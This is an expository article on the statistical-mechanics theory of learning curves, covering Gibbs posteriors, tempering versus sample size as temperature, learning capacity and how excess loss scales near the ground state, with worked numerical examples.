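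ρₙ₊₁(g) = g ρₙ(g) / G(n), where G(n) = ∫ g ρₙ(g) dg.

The divisor G(n) is the average ability of the survivors, which is the ratio Z(n+1)/Z(n) from that count, so the sequence of divisors is the learning curve. Applying the step n times gives

ρₙ(g) = gⁿ ρ₀(g) / ∫ gⁿ ρ₀(g) dg.

If every ability from 0 to 1 is equally common at the start, then ρₙ(g) = (n + 1)gⁿ and the average error is 1/(n + 2). It falls from 50% before training to 8.3% after ten examples and 1% after a hundred. If instead half of the networks are perfect and the other half are right 90% of the time, the average error is 5% at the start, 2.6% after ten examples and about three in a million after a hundred. The error falls exponentially in the second case because there is a gap between the perfect networks and the next best. Without a gap, it falls as 1/n, since some nearly perfect networks always remain.

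Like the ratio Z(n+1)/Z(n), the formula divides one average by another, so it is approximate. Hertz and colleagues expect it to work well when the training set is small compared with the number of possible inputs. They also report a test by Schwartz and colleagues, in which the task was to recognise two or more separate clumps of ones in strings of 9 to 11 bits. Schwartz and colleagues estimated ρ₀ by enumeration and compared the predicted curve with one they calculated directly. The curves had the same shape, including the exponential approach to perfect performance, but their values differed, which Hertz and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the estimate of ρ₀.

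One weakness of the formula is that nobody can calculate ρ₀ for a network of substantial size. Another is that it treats all survivors alike, whereas a real training run follows one path through weight space and so may favour some over others.

Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, tested the predicted curves on networks trained by the usual method, back-propagation, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the training error. One task was to tell whether more than half of 50 binary inputs were ones, and the other was to tell whether 50 inputs between 0 and 1 added up to more than 25. They trained 20 networks at each training-set size n from 40 to 500. The error fell exponentially on the binary task and as 1/n on the other, consistent with the theory.

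The theory's curves matched the experiments better than its explanation did, because Cohn and Tesauro's preliminary work on the binary task found no gap between perfect networks and the next best. A perceptron can disagree with the majority rule on just one of the 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, so almost perfect networks exist. Cohn and Tesauro suggested that training might somehow avoid these networks. If not, they said, either the theory does not apply to back-propagation or it needs another source of exponential behaviour.

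### From least error to a Gibbs distribution

Exhaustive learning discards a network after one wrong answer. This rule doesn't suit networks with continuous outputs, which are almost never exactly right. Levin, Tishby and Solla (1989), in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, found a less severe penalty by combining two ways of choosing a network.

Levin and colleagues required two criteria for choosing a network to agree. The first selects the network with the smallest total error on the training set, using an error function ε(w, x) that measures how badly network w does on example x. The second assumes that each network gives every example a probability p(x | w), and selects the network with the greatest likelihood.

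Most formulas for turning errors into probabilities fail this requirement. Suppose p is proportional to 1/(1 + ε). A network with an error of 1 on each of two examples has a total error of 2 and a likelihood proportional to 0.25. Another network with errors of 0 and 2.2 has a larger total error, but its likelihood is proportional to 0.31, so the engineer and the statistician choose differently. To prevent this, the product of the probabilities must depend only on the sum of the errors, and the function that turns sums into products is the exponential:

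p(x | w) = exp(−β ε(w, x)) / z(β), where z(β) = ∫ exp(−β ε(w, x)) dx.

The normaliser z(β) also has to be the same for every network, or the likelihood would favour some networks for reasons unrelated to their errors. This holds for squared error, because p is a bell curve and the area under it does not depend on where it is centred. It can fail for other error functions. If a model consists of 20 points on a line and the error is the distance from an example to the nearest point, z is up to 20 times larger when the points are far apart than when they all coincide.

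The last step is Bayes' rule. With a prior ρ₀(w) over networks, the posterior after n examples is

ρₙ(w) = ρ₀(w) exp(−β Σ ε(w, xᵢ)) / Zₙ,

where the sum runs over the training set. This is a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists also call a Gibbs distribution, with the training error as energy and Zₙ as partition function. The lecture notes by Grant and colleagues give the Bayesian evidence in these terms as Zₙ divided by z(β)ⁿ. With log loss the whole derivation is unnecessary, because log loss is already minus the logarithm of a probability.

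The requirement does not fix β. One way to set it is to match the model's expected error to the final training error. For squared error, this gives β = 1/(2 × training error), so a network trained to a squared error of 0.04 has β = 12.5, which corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2.

Tishby, Levin and Solla predict the next example by averaging p(x | w) over the posterior. They then approximate the average over training sets by averaging the numerator and denominator of the resulting fraction separately. The result is ∫ ρ₀(w) g(w)ⁿ⁺¹ dw / ∫ ρ₀(w) g(w)ⁿ dw, where g(w) is now the average probability that network w gives to an example. This is the learning curve of exhaustive learning, with each example given a graded score instead of being marked right or wrong. A later paper with the same title, *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural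 Networks* (1990), applied the approach to the contiguity problem. The prediction probability correlated closely with how well networks performed outside the training set, so it could be used to choose between architectures.

### The same theory without physics

Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, derive this theory without statistical mechanics. They ask which distribution over networks adds the least information to the prior, given only that it sums to one and has a specified average training error. That is Jaynes's problem with networks as states, and its solution is the same Gibbs distribution. They prove that, under the assumptions of Tishby, Levin and Solla, their measure of predictive performance equals that group's measure up to a constant factor. Their version does not need the normaliser z to be the same for every network, and it covers any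 model with adjustable parameters.

So the formula does not depend on heat baths, and someone who distrusts physical analogies can still use it. If this makes the physics unnecessary for networks, it does so for gases too, because Jaynes had derived the statistical mechanics of ordinary matter in the same way. But his argument gives no reason to think that training produces the distribution with the greatest entropy. Bilbro and Van den Bout acknowledge that the true distribution depends on the details of the training procedure, and they only hope that those details matter less than the model, the data and the final error.

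They tested that hope on a network of 20 units that learn to spread themselves along a line where the data are dense. In 5,000 training runs with 40 examples each, the errors on the full distribution roughly followed the predictions, which were 0.017 for a training error of 0.01 and 0.021 for a training error of 0.02. The theory failed when there were fewer examples than units. The authors had no experience with models of more than about 50 parameters, so the test provides little evidence about large networks.

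They also worked out a case of overtraining. A learner estimates a constant from a few measurements whose noise has variance 1, and starts out very confident of a value that is wrong by 2. Their formula gives a squared error of 3 as the point where training should stop. The learner's confidence keeps its estimate from moving much, so a lower training error, which means a higher β, would only narrow its predictions around the wrong value.

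### Spread, decline and return

By the early 1990s, the statistical mechanics of learning was an established branch of physics. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby calculated learning curves for realisable and unrealisable rules. Watkin, Rau and Biehl reviewed the field in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 1993, and Haussler, Kearns and colleagues used some of the field's ideas to prove rigorous bounds in 1996. Engel and Van den Broeck's textbook, *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, followed in 2001. Meanwhile, Sumio Watanabe was developing a separate theory for models with redundant parameters.

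Most machine-learning researchers did not take up the statistical-mechanics approach. They already had a theory of generalisation, started by Leslie Valiant in 1984, that gives guarantees for any source of data, however unfavourable. Physicists calculated the average behaviour for one made-up source, usually with random inputs. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) points out that their calculations revealed much richer behaviour than the worst-case bounds. But the calculations covered only simple networks, and practitioners were moving away from neural networks anyway. One of the methods that replaced them, the support vector machine of 1992, took its training procedure partly from an idea by physicists. According to *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019), the physicists' approximations probably had more influence on practice in unsupervised learning, which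 looks for structure in unlabelled data, but there too the early applications rarely involved neural networks.

Interest returned with deep learning in the 2010s. In 2017 Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argued that the old theory could explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data still generalise. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which *Learning About Learning* (2026) mentions when introducing the Hopfield model to physics students. Two reviews, *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), cover the revival, and the later one still cites Engel and Van den Broeck.

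Newer work extends calculations like Gardner's to bigger models. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), for instance, studies the best possible learning in a network with several layers when examples and parameters are similar in number. According to *Neural networks* (2023), the replica method gives exact answers for perceptrons and for networks whose branches do not overlap, but the behaviour of training algorithms away from equilibrium is an open problem.

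## Is the number of examples the temperature, or is there a second one?

The Gibbs distribution that Levin, Tishby and Solla derived contains two numbers that multiply the loss. The errors on n examples add up to n times the average training loss Lₙ(w), so the weight of a hypothesis w is

exp(−βn Lₙ(w)).

Either the number of examples, n, or the parameter β can be treated as the inverse temperature, and researchers have chosen differently. Balasubramanian, like Bialek and colleagues, uses log loss with β = 1, so n is the inverse temperature. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) does the same. Watanabe calls β the inverse temperature and treats it as an exponent on the likelihood. Seung and colleagues also use β, and their temperature 1/β measures the noise in the training process.

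Doubling n changes the formula in the same way as doubling β, except that the new examples also change Lₙ(w).

A tempered posterior is a distribution proportional to p(w) × likelihood^β, where p(w) is the prior. It equals the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary Bayesian posterior at β = 1, and as β goes to infinity it concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training loss. Some researchers apply the exponent to the prior as well. According to *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), this is almost always equivalent to tempering the likelihood and changing the prior. For example, raising a Gaussian prior over a weight to the power β divides its variance by β.

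### Counting the same tosses ten times

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and the learner starts with a uniform prior over the probability q of heads. The likelihood is q⁷(1 − q)³. Raising it to the power β = 10 gives q⁷⁰(1 − q)³⁰, which is the likelihood of 70 heads in 100 tosses, so the two posteriors are identical.

Ninety more real tosses would probably have given a different result. If the coin is fair, they would add 45 heads on average, for a total of 52 in 100.

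| Data and β | Mean of posterior | Standard deviation | Probability that q is below ½ | Expected loss on the next toss of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10, β = 1 | 0.667 | 0.131 | 11% | 0.752 |
| 7 heads in 10, β = 10 | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.003% | 0.777 |
| 52 heads in 100, β = 1 | 0.520 | 0.049 | 35% | 0.694 |

Raising β makes the learner almost certain that the coin favours heads, even though a fair coin gives at least as many heads 17% of the time. Its predictions get worse, while the learner with 100 real tosses comes close to the lowest possible loss of 0.693. If the true rate of heads were 0.7, raising β would have helped, but only by luck.

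The coin also shows that n and β differ, because n affects the observed frequency of heads, f, and β does not. Samengo, in *Estimating probabilities from experimental frequencies*, writes the posterior as the prior times exp(−n D(f, q)), divided by a partition function, where D(f, q) is the divergence from f to q. This form is exact because Samengo measures divergence from the observed frequency, whereas Bialek and colleagues measured it from the unknown truth. With tempering, the exponent becomes −βn D(f, q), so for a given f the posterior depends on n and β only through their product. But f depends on the tosses. For a fair coin, it typically differs from the true rate by 0.16 after 10 tosses and by 0.05 after 100, whatever the value of β.

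The same holds approximately for any model with a single best setting of the parameters and a loss that curves upward in every direction around it. For such a model, Watanabe's formula gives a posterior that is a bell curve centred on the best fit to the training set, with a width proportional to 1/√(βn). The distance from the centre to the truth is typically proportional to 1/√n, whatever β is. If the model is correct, the width matches this typical distance at β = 1. At β = 10 the posterior is too narrow by a factor of about 3.

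In data cloning, statisticians deliberately copy the data set K times and sample from the resulting posterior, which is the tempered posterior at β = K. *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning* (2013) describes this as K experimenters all happening to get identical results. *Approximate maximum likelihood estimation using data-cloning ABC* (2015) explains that as K grows, the posterior mean approaches the best-fit value, and K times the posterior variance approaches the variance of that estimate. With 100 copies of the ten tosses, the posterior mean is 0.6996 and 100 times the variance is 0.02095. The standard formula for the variance of the frequency, f(1 − f)/n, gives 0.021. Multiplying by K corrects for the copies making the posterior artificially narrow.

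Counting an example more than once can also be justified. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* interprets a classifier's tempered likelihood as β observations of each label. With ten classes and a uniform prior over the predicted probabilities, the learner assigns the observed label a probability of 18% at β = 1, 55% at β = 10 and 92% at β = 100. A high β therefore expresses a belief that the labels are reliable, which is sensible if, say, several people checked each one. This may be part of why neural networks sometimes predict better with β above 1.

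### Cooling and collecting data have different effects

*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) shows that the average of any quantity over the tempered posterior changes with β at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the log-likelihood. For the total training loss, this is the familiar rule that the average energy falls at a rate equal to the energy's variance, so raising β can never increase the average training loss. This holds for every model and data set, but it doesn't determine how the loss on new examples changes.

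The noisy linear rule that Grant and colleagues use to illustrate overfitting separates the two effects. A learner fits N weights to outputs with noise of variance σ², and its weight for each network is the exponential of −β times the total squared error. Let β₀ = 1/(2σ²), the value that matches the noise. For large n,

average squared error on the training set = σ² + (N/2n)(1/β − 1/β₀)

expected log loss on a new example = N/2n + β/(2β₀) + ½ ln(π/β).

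Grant and colleagues get the training error by differentiating the average of ln Z with respect to β. They get the loss on a new example by differentiating the same average with respect to n and adding a term for the normaliser z(β).

With ten weights, 100 examples and noise of variance 1, β₀ is 0.5. At that β, the training error is 1.00 and the loss on a new example is 1.47. Raising β tenfold lowers the training error to 0.91 but raises the loss to 4.82. Keeping β at 0.5 and using ten times as many examples leaves the training error at 1.00 and lowers the loss to 1.42, almost the minimum for this amount of noise.

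### The case for each temperature

LaMont and Wiggins considered treating either the sample size n or a separate exponent β on the likelihood as the inverse temperature, and chose n. One reason is that Bayes' rule applies at any sample size, but the only tempered posterior it gives is the one with β = 1.

For a coin with q = 0.7 and β = 10, the tempered probabilities of heads and tails are 0.7¹⁰ and 0.3¹⁰, which add up to only 0.028 instead of 1. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* describes making up the difference, for β above 1, by adding an outcome that never occurs in the data. Here that outcome would have a probability of 97%, which is hard to believe after ten tosses that all came up heads or tails.

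The objection is weaker for Gaussian noise of fixed variance, because the exponent β then has the same effect as dividing the assumed variance by β. The tempered posterior is therefore an ordinary Bayesian posterior for someone who expects less noise. In the linear rule, choosing β means choosing a noise level, and β₀ is the correct choice.

Their other reason is that the average energy is the loss on the next example only if n is the inverse temperature. If β is the inverse temperature, the average energy is the average training loss over the posterior. In the linear rule at β = β₀, this training loss equals the noise variance for any number of weights, so it leaves out the extra loss from estimating them. The loss on a new example includes that extra loss as the term N/2n. LaMont and Wiggins also want their principle of indifference to reproduce the Akaike information criterion, a standard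 score that adds one unit of loss per parameter to a model's best fit. The principle does so only if n is the inverse temperature.

They acknowledge that β is easier to calculate with. It varies continuously, whereas n changes in whole steps and requires differences instead of derivatives. Varying β also connects the Bayesian posterior to the best-fit point, and a computer can do this without new data.

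Samplers use β to compute the evidence. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, describes the usual method, which steps through a series of β values from 0 to 1. At β = 0 the sampler draws from the prior, which is easy, and each increase in β moves it closer to the posterior. The average log-likelihood at each β is the slope of ln Z, so integrating it over β gives ln Z.

For the ten tosses, the average total loss falls from 10 at β = 0 to 6.55 at β = 1. Averaged over β from 0 to 1, it is 7.19, which equals −ln Z. Predicting the tosses one at a time with β = 1, in any order, gives ten losses that also sum to 7.19. The two temperatures thus give two ways to get from the prior to the same posterior. One is to raise β gradually with all the data included, and the other is to add one example at a time at β = 1.

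The tempering ladder can fail if the posterior lies in a region that holds a tiny share of the prior. If that share is a billionth, 10,000 samples from the prior will almost certainly miss the region, and small random moves rarely lead there. At a first-order phase transition, where the favoured states change abruptly with β, the sampler can then be stuck among states that are no longer favoured. Yallup's method instead lowers a ceiling on the energy, softened so that the samples can move efficiently beneath it. In his tests on synthetic models, it crossed a first-order transition where tempering failed.

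Whether n or β is treated as the inverse temperature matters less for the heat capacity. *Partition function approach to non-Gaussian likelihoods* (2024) varies β and finds that the heat capacity, in units of Boltzmann's constant, is half the number of parameters. For a simple gas, it is half the number of ways the gas can store energy. LaMont and Wiggins get the same result by varying n. In the linear rule with ten weights, both conventions give 5.

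### The high-temperature limit

There is a limit in which n and β really are interchangeable. Seung and colleagues introduced it, and Biehl works through it for a perceptron student with N weights that learns from a teacher. The energy is the number of training examples the student gets wrong, and β goes to zero while the number of examples grows as

n = αN/β,

with α fixed. Each example has almost no influence, but there are a great many of them. Biehl sums this up as "Almost nothing is learned from infinitely many examples".

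A student with generalisation error ε keeps all its weight after an example it gets right and a fraction exp(−β) after one it gets wrong, so on average an example multiplies its weight by 1 − ε(1 − exp(−β)). For ε = 0.1, minus the logarithm of this factor, divided by β, is 0.065 at β = 1, 0.096 at β = 0.1 and 0.0996 at β = 0.01. As β falls, this value approaches ε, so in this limit averaging the energy and averaging the Boltzmann factor give the same answer.

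Random differences between training sets also matter less as β falls with α fixed. With 100 weights and α = 5, the exponent for this student averages 50 at any β. Its standard deviation across training sets is 6.7 at β = 1 with 500 examples, and 0.67 at β = 0.01 with 50,000 examples. A student's training error therefore equals its generalisation error in the limit β → 0 at fixed α.

To find which students hold most of the probability, Biehl groups them by their overlap R with the teacher, which is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. It is 1 for a perfect student and 0 for one that guesses. The number of students at overlap R, or their volume if the weights are continuous, grows as exp(N s(R)), where s(R) is the entropy per weight. The free energy per weight, multiplied by β, is then

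βf = α ε(R) − s(R),

and its lowest point gives the typical student. Neither n nor β appears on the right except through α = βn/N. A network of 1,000 weights with 50,000 examples at β = 0.1 behaves like one with 500,000 examples at β = 0.01.

For continuous weights, ε(R) is arccos(R)/π. The students at overlap R form a sphere of radius √(1 − R²), so s(R) is ½ ln(1 − R²), up to a constant. At α = 3, βf has its minimum of 1.10 at R = 0.69, compared with 1.50 at R = 0, where students are guessing, and 1.47 at R = 0.95. Students at R = 0.95 make fewer errors than those at 0.69, but there are far fewer of them. The learning curve is the value of ε at this minimum as α grows.

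Overfitting disappears in this limit, because no student can do better on the training set than on new examples. The limit also cannot show how the results depend on β separately from n. Seung and colleagues found that it is still a very good approximation for perceptrons learning realisable rules. For rules that no student can reproduce exactly, it generally gets the shape of the learning curve wrong. Lowering the temperature does not always reduce the generalisation error for these rules, so cooling cannot substitute for more data.

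In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr checked the infinite-temperature limit on networks with a layer of hidden units. They simulated training with 50 inputs at β = 0.8, far from infinite temperature, and saw the same kinds of transition that the theory predicts. Near zero temperature, they expect a transition to perfect generalisation once the number of examples is of the same order as the number of weights.

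Away from the limit, a theory needs both the number of examples and the temperature. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) describes deep networks using two controls, the effective amount of data relative to model size and a temperature. In this account, corrupting the training data lowers the effective amount of data, and stopping training early raises the temperature. Adjusting one control can sometimes compensate for a change in the other, but the direction of the adjustment depends on the starting point. The argument is qualitative, and the paper does not calculate the phase boundaries for any real network.

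### Energy that grows with the data

Doubling the number of atoms in a crystal doubles both its energy and its entropy, so the balance between them at a given temperature stays the same. In learning, the total loss grows with the number of examples, while the entropy grows with the number of weights, and these two numbers can vary independently.

This is why Grant and colleagues can differentiate ln Z with respect to n while keeping the number of weights fixed, a step they call unusual for a system in a heat bath. Adding atoms to a crystal adds variables to its state, whereas adding examples changes the energies of the hypotheses without adding hypotheses, so they can calculate the loss on the next example from Z.

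The product βn, the inverse temperature times the number of examples, also determines how much data a large model needs. Suppose a student has 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible students, and nearly all of them are wrong about half the time. In the high-temperature limit, their combined Boltzmann weight is about exp(693 − βn/2), since 1,000 ln 2 is 693, and the one perfect student has a Boltzmann weight of 1. The perfect student cannot outweigh the rest until βn exceeds 1,386. With 2,000 weights the figure is 2,773. Students that are partly right raise the requirement further, but it remains proportional to the number of weights. Seung and colleagues conclude that n should generally grow in proportion to N, the number of weights, for learning to have a lasting effect on the error of a very large network.

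If n grows much more slowly than N, entropy dominates and the student's performance stays near chance. If N is fixed, increasing n raises the total loss of bad hypotheses but not their entropy, so the hypotheses with the least expected loss eventually hold almost all of the probability.

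## What happens in the zero-temperature limit, when the training set grows very large?

As the training set grows, probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the least expected loss, which are the ground states of the learning problem. How fast this happens depends on how much prior probability lies on hypotheses whose expected loss is only slightly higher.

The partition function Z(n) = ∫ ρ(D) exp(−nD) dD weights hypotheses at divergence D from the truth by the Boltzmann factor exp(−nD). After 1,000 examples, this factor is 0.37 at D = 0.001 and 0.00005 at D = 0.01. Ten times as many examples shrink the range of D that contributes significantly to the integral about tenfold, so for very large n, Z(n) depends only on the shape of ρ(D) close to zero.

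### Counting hypotheses near the truth

Suppose a model has K parameters and every small change in them alters its predictions. At the true setting D is zero, its lowest possible value, so it has no slope there and rises quadratically with distance. Moving twice as far from the truth makes D four times as large. The settings with divergence below D therefore fill an ellipsoid whose width grows as √D and whose volume grows as D^(K/2). If the prior is smooth, the share of prior probability inside the ellipsoid grows in the same way. The density of states is the derivative of that share, which gives the form that Bialek and colleagues use:

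ρ(D) ∝ D^((K−2)/2).

With ten parameters, halving D reduces the share of the prior within it 32-fold. Substituting x = nD in the integral turns Z into a constant times n^(−K/2), so

−ln Z(n) = (K/2) ln n + a constant.

The prior and the Fisher information affect only the constant term. The expected excess loss on the next example is the increase in −ln Z from n to n + 1, which is about K/(2n) for a model with K parameters. With ten parameters, it is about 0.005 after 1,000 examples.

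A coin has one parameter, so the formula gives 1/(2n). The table compares this with the exact excess loss for a learner who starts with a uniform prior and tosses a fair coin.

| Tosses n | Exact expected excess loss | 1/(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 |

Even with a huge training set, almost all the probability lies slightly away from the ground state. In the partition function, the weight at divergence D is proportional to D^((K−2)/2) exp(−nD), so D has mean K/(2n) and standard deviation √(K/2)/n. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.0007. Less than one part in 100,000 of the weight lies at or below half the mean divergence, because so few hypotheses are that close to the truth. Adding more data moves the weight closer to the ground state but does not change this fraction.

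This picture assumes that the weight is centred on the truth. A real posterior is centred on the best fit to the sample, which has an excess loss of about K/(2n) on average. A Gibbs learner, which outputs one hypothesis drawn from the posterior, therefore has an expected excess loss of K/n. Averaging the predictions of the whole posterior halves this to K/(2n).

### Equipartition and learning capacity

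A gas obeys the same law. An atom's kinetic energy is quadratic in its momentum, so the same integral gives an average energy of T/2 for each direction of motion. This is the equipartition theorem. A helium atom moves in three directions, so its average kinetic energy is 3T/2. A xenon atom is 33 times heavier but has the same average.

LaMont and Wiggins compare a gas in K dimensions with a model that has K parameters. The gas has average energy E₀ + K/(2β), where E₀ is its ground-state energy. The model has expected loss H + K/(2n), where H is the entropy of the source. Each parameter adds 1/(2n) to the expected loss whatever its role in the model, which is why the Akaike information criterion can apply the same penalty to all of them. The best fit has a training loss K/(2n) below that of the truth and an expected loss K/(2n) above it. The criterion corrects for both differences by adding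 K/n to the training loss per example, or one unit of total loss per parameter.

LaMont and Wiggins define learning capacity, the counterpart of heat capacity, as

C = −n² dU/dn,

where U is the expected loss on the next example. The factor n² converts a change in n into a change in the temperature 1/n. If U = H + K/(2n), then C = K/2, so the learning capacity is half the number of parameters that the data determine.

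Their main example is a learner who estimates K unknown means from measurements with noise of variance σ². The learner's prior for each mean is a bell curve of variance τ². The ratio n₀ = σ²/τ² is the number of measurements that the prior is worth. Averaged over data sets, and over true means drawn from the prior,

−ln Z = nH + (K/2) ln(1 + n/n₀).

The first derivative gives an excess loss of K/(2(n + n₀)). Differentiating again and multiplying by −n² gives

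C = K / (2(1 + n₀/n)²).

For ten means and a prior worth 100 measurements, the values are as follows.

| Measurements n | Excess loss | K/(2n) | Learning capacity C | Entropy relative to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1.25 | −0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 | 4.13 | −7.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 | 4.90 | −18.1 |

When n is much smaller than n₀, the prior constrains the parameters far more than the data do. The capacity is close to zero and the predictions are much better than expected from K/(2n). LaMont and Wiggins call this high-temperature freeze-out. They compare it to the positions of gas atoms, which add nothing to the heat capacity because the walls of the container confine them at any temperature.

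The good predictions at small n depend on the prior being right. If each true mean lies three prior standard deviations from the prior's centre, the excess loss after ten measurements is about 0.37 instead of 0.045.

### Entropy and freeze-out

The entropy in the last column keeps falling, by about (K/2) ln n for large n. Each fourfold increase in n halves the width of the posterior in every direction, which removes ln 2 of entropy per parameter. The entropy has no lower bound, because more data can always determine further decimal places of a continuous parameter.

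The classical formula for the entropy of a gas also goes to minus infinity as the temperature falls to zero. But in quantum mechanics the energy levels are discrete, so the entropy of a real system falls only to the logarithm of its number of ground states. The entropy of a learner with discrete hypotheses has a lower limit too. For 100 equally likely thresholds, the entropy relative to the prior cannot fall below −ln 100, or about −4.6.

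LaMont and Wiggins consider a case in which the unknown means must be whole numbers and the noise has variance 15. After one measurement the uncertainty in a mean is 3.9, so many whole numbers are plausible and the learner behaves as if the mean were continuous, with a capacity of K/2. Once the uncertainty is much smaller than 1, only one whole number is plausible and the capacity drops to zero. For a single mean, the nearest whole number to the average is wrong 32% of the time after 60 measurements, 5% after 240 and 0.006% after 960. This is low-temperature freeze-out, like that of a molecule's vibration, which stops contributing to the heat capacity when T is far below the energy of its first excited level.

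As in exhaustive learning, the gap above the ground state makes the approach to the limit exponential. In a typical sample, the weight of a neighbouring whole number falls roughly as exp(−n/30). The average over samples falls more slowly, because most mistakes come from rare samples whose mean lands about halfway between two whole numbers. The chance of choosing the wrong number therefore falls roughly as exp(−n/120).

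Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that generalisation error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, when the training error varies smoothly with continuous weights, but that discrete weights can produce a sudden jump to perfect generalisation.

### Measuring the capacity of trained networks

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated C for networks trained in the usual way. At each of about 15 values of n, they trained 100 networks and measured their loss on held-out data. They fitted a smooth curve to the loss and calculated C from the curve's slope. For an image classifier with 298,542 weights, trained on 50,000 small photographs, C was about 5,800. That is 1.9% of the number of weights, whereas it would be 50% if C equalled K/2. For a text model with 14 million weights, C was 0.1%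 of the number of weights.

For most of the networks, the capacity levelled off at both small and large n. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting more data in the small-n regime and trying a different architecture in the large-n regime, where the excess loss falls only as 1/n. Some of their estimates are very uncertain, such as 609 ± 560 for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They also fitted an S-shaped curve, which always levels off at both ends, although a polynomial gave similar estimates.

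The image classifier's capacity C plateaus at 5,800 at large n, but it probably rises again as n grows further. If C stayed at 5,800, unlimited data could lower the loss by only 5,800/50,000, or 0.12, from 0.43 to 0.31. That is a high minimum loss for photographs that people can label fairly reliably.

### Two limits with the same name

β and n both multiply the loss, so sending either to infinity counts as cooling to zero temperature. Sending β to infinity selects the hypothesis with the least error on a fixed training set, while sending n to infinity at any fixed β selects the one with the least expected loss.

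Suppose a learner has two rules, one wrong on 10% of inputs and the other on 12%, whose mistakes are independent. With 100 examples, the worse rule makes fewer training errors about 29% of the time, and an infinite β then gives it all the probability. With 10,000 examples, this happens about three times in a million. At that size, even a low β strongly favours the better rule. The worse rule typically makes 200 more mistakes, so at β = 0.1 its weight relative to the better rule is exp(−20), or two in a billion. At the same β and 100 examples, its relative weight is typically 0.82, so the two rules still have similar probabilities.

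Neither rule is perfect, so this target is unrealisable, and the ground-state energy is above zero. Meir and Merhav (1995), in *On the Stochastic Complexity of Learning Realizable and Unrealizable Rules*, analyse this case for yes-or-no rules. Their learner gives each label a probability proportional to exp(−β) if the rule gets it wrong and 1 if the rule gets it right. If the best available rule has error rate λ, the learner's average loss per example approaches

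βλ + ln(1 + exp(−β))

as n grows. The remaining excess shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)/n.

The loss is lowest at β = ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.1 this is 2.2, which gives the rule's answer a probability of 90%, the rate at which the rule is right, and a loss of 0.33 per example. At β = 10 the loss is 1.00, and it grows without bound as β goes to infinity, because the learner becomes certain of every prediction while the best rule is still wrong one time in ten. Meir and Merhav conclude that minimising training error does not compress the labels best, even with unlimited data. An infinite β is the best choice for large n only when the target is realisable.

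### Other densities near the ground state

The K/(2n) law requires D to rise quadratically around the truth. Meir and Merhav treat a more general case in which the loss rises as the s-th power of the distance. The coefficient of ln n in −ln Z is then K/s, or K/2 in the quadratic case.

Noiseless yes-or-no rules usually have s = 1. If a threshold is off by a small amount, the fraction of inputs it mislabels is proportional to that amount, so −ln Z grows as K ln n and the excess loss is K/n. *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proves this for noiseless classifiers of any architecture. The loss per parameter is twice that of a noisy model, even though the parameters converge faster, with an error of about 1/n instead of 1/√n. This is because a small parameter error raises the loss in proportion to the error, not to its square.

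LaMont and Wiggins find the same effect when a learner estimates the upper end of a range from numbers drawn uniformly within it. This model has one parameter, but its learning capacity is 1 instead of ½.

The loss falls faster if the ground states hold a positive share of the prior. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 but never fall between 0.4 and 0.5, and the true threshold lies in that gap. Every threshold in the gap is then perfect, and the gap holds 10% of a uniform prior. For large n, Z is about 0.1 + 1.8/n, where the second term comes from thresholds just outside the gap, so the excess loss is about 18/n². After 1,000 examples it is 0.000018, compared with 0.001 under the K/n law. Amari and colleagues (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, derive this 1/n² curve with the annealed approximation. When the labels are noisy and the learner allows for noise, their curve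 is c + a/n, where c is the loss that more data cannot remove.

The density can also vanish faster than any power of D. This happens when the learner has infinitely many parameters and the prior restrains them just enough to make learning possible. Bialek and colleagues consider ρ(D) ≈ A exp(−B/D^μ) with μ > 0. The largest contribution to Z comes from the D that minimises B/D^μ + nD, and this D shrinks only as n^(−1/(μ+1)). −ln Z therefore grows as n^(μ/(μ+1)), and the excess loss falls as n^(−1/(μ+1)).

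Bialek and colleagues calculate one such case in full. A learner estimates a probability density on an interval of length L, and the only prior assumption is that the density is smooth over a length scale l, which gives μ = 1. The method resembles drawing a histogram whose bins get narrower as data arrive. For a nearly uniform density there are about √(nL/l) bins, and −ln Z is about half that number. If L is 16 times l, 10,000 examples support 400 bins and leave an excess loss of 0.01, while a million examples support 4,000 bins and leave 0.001. A hundredfold increase in data therefore reduces the loss tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for a model with fixed K. The learning capacity never levels off, because the learner can estimate more parameters as data are added. Bialek and colleagues were troubled that the result depends on l, which the modeller has to choose or learn from the data.

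| Hypotheses near the ground state | Growth of −ln Z with n | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| K parameters, quadratic rise | (K/2) ln n | K/(2n) |
| K parameters, linear rise | K ln n | K/n |
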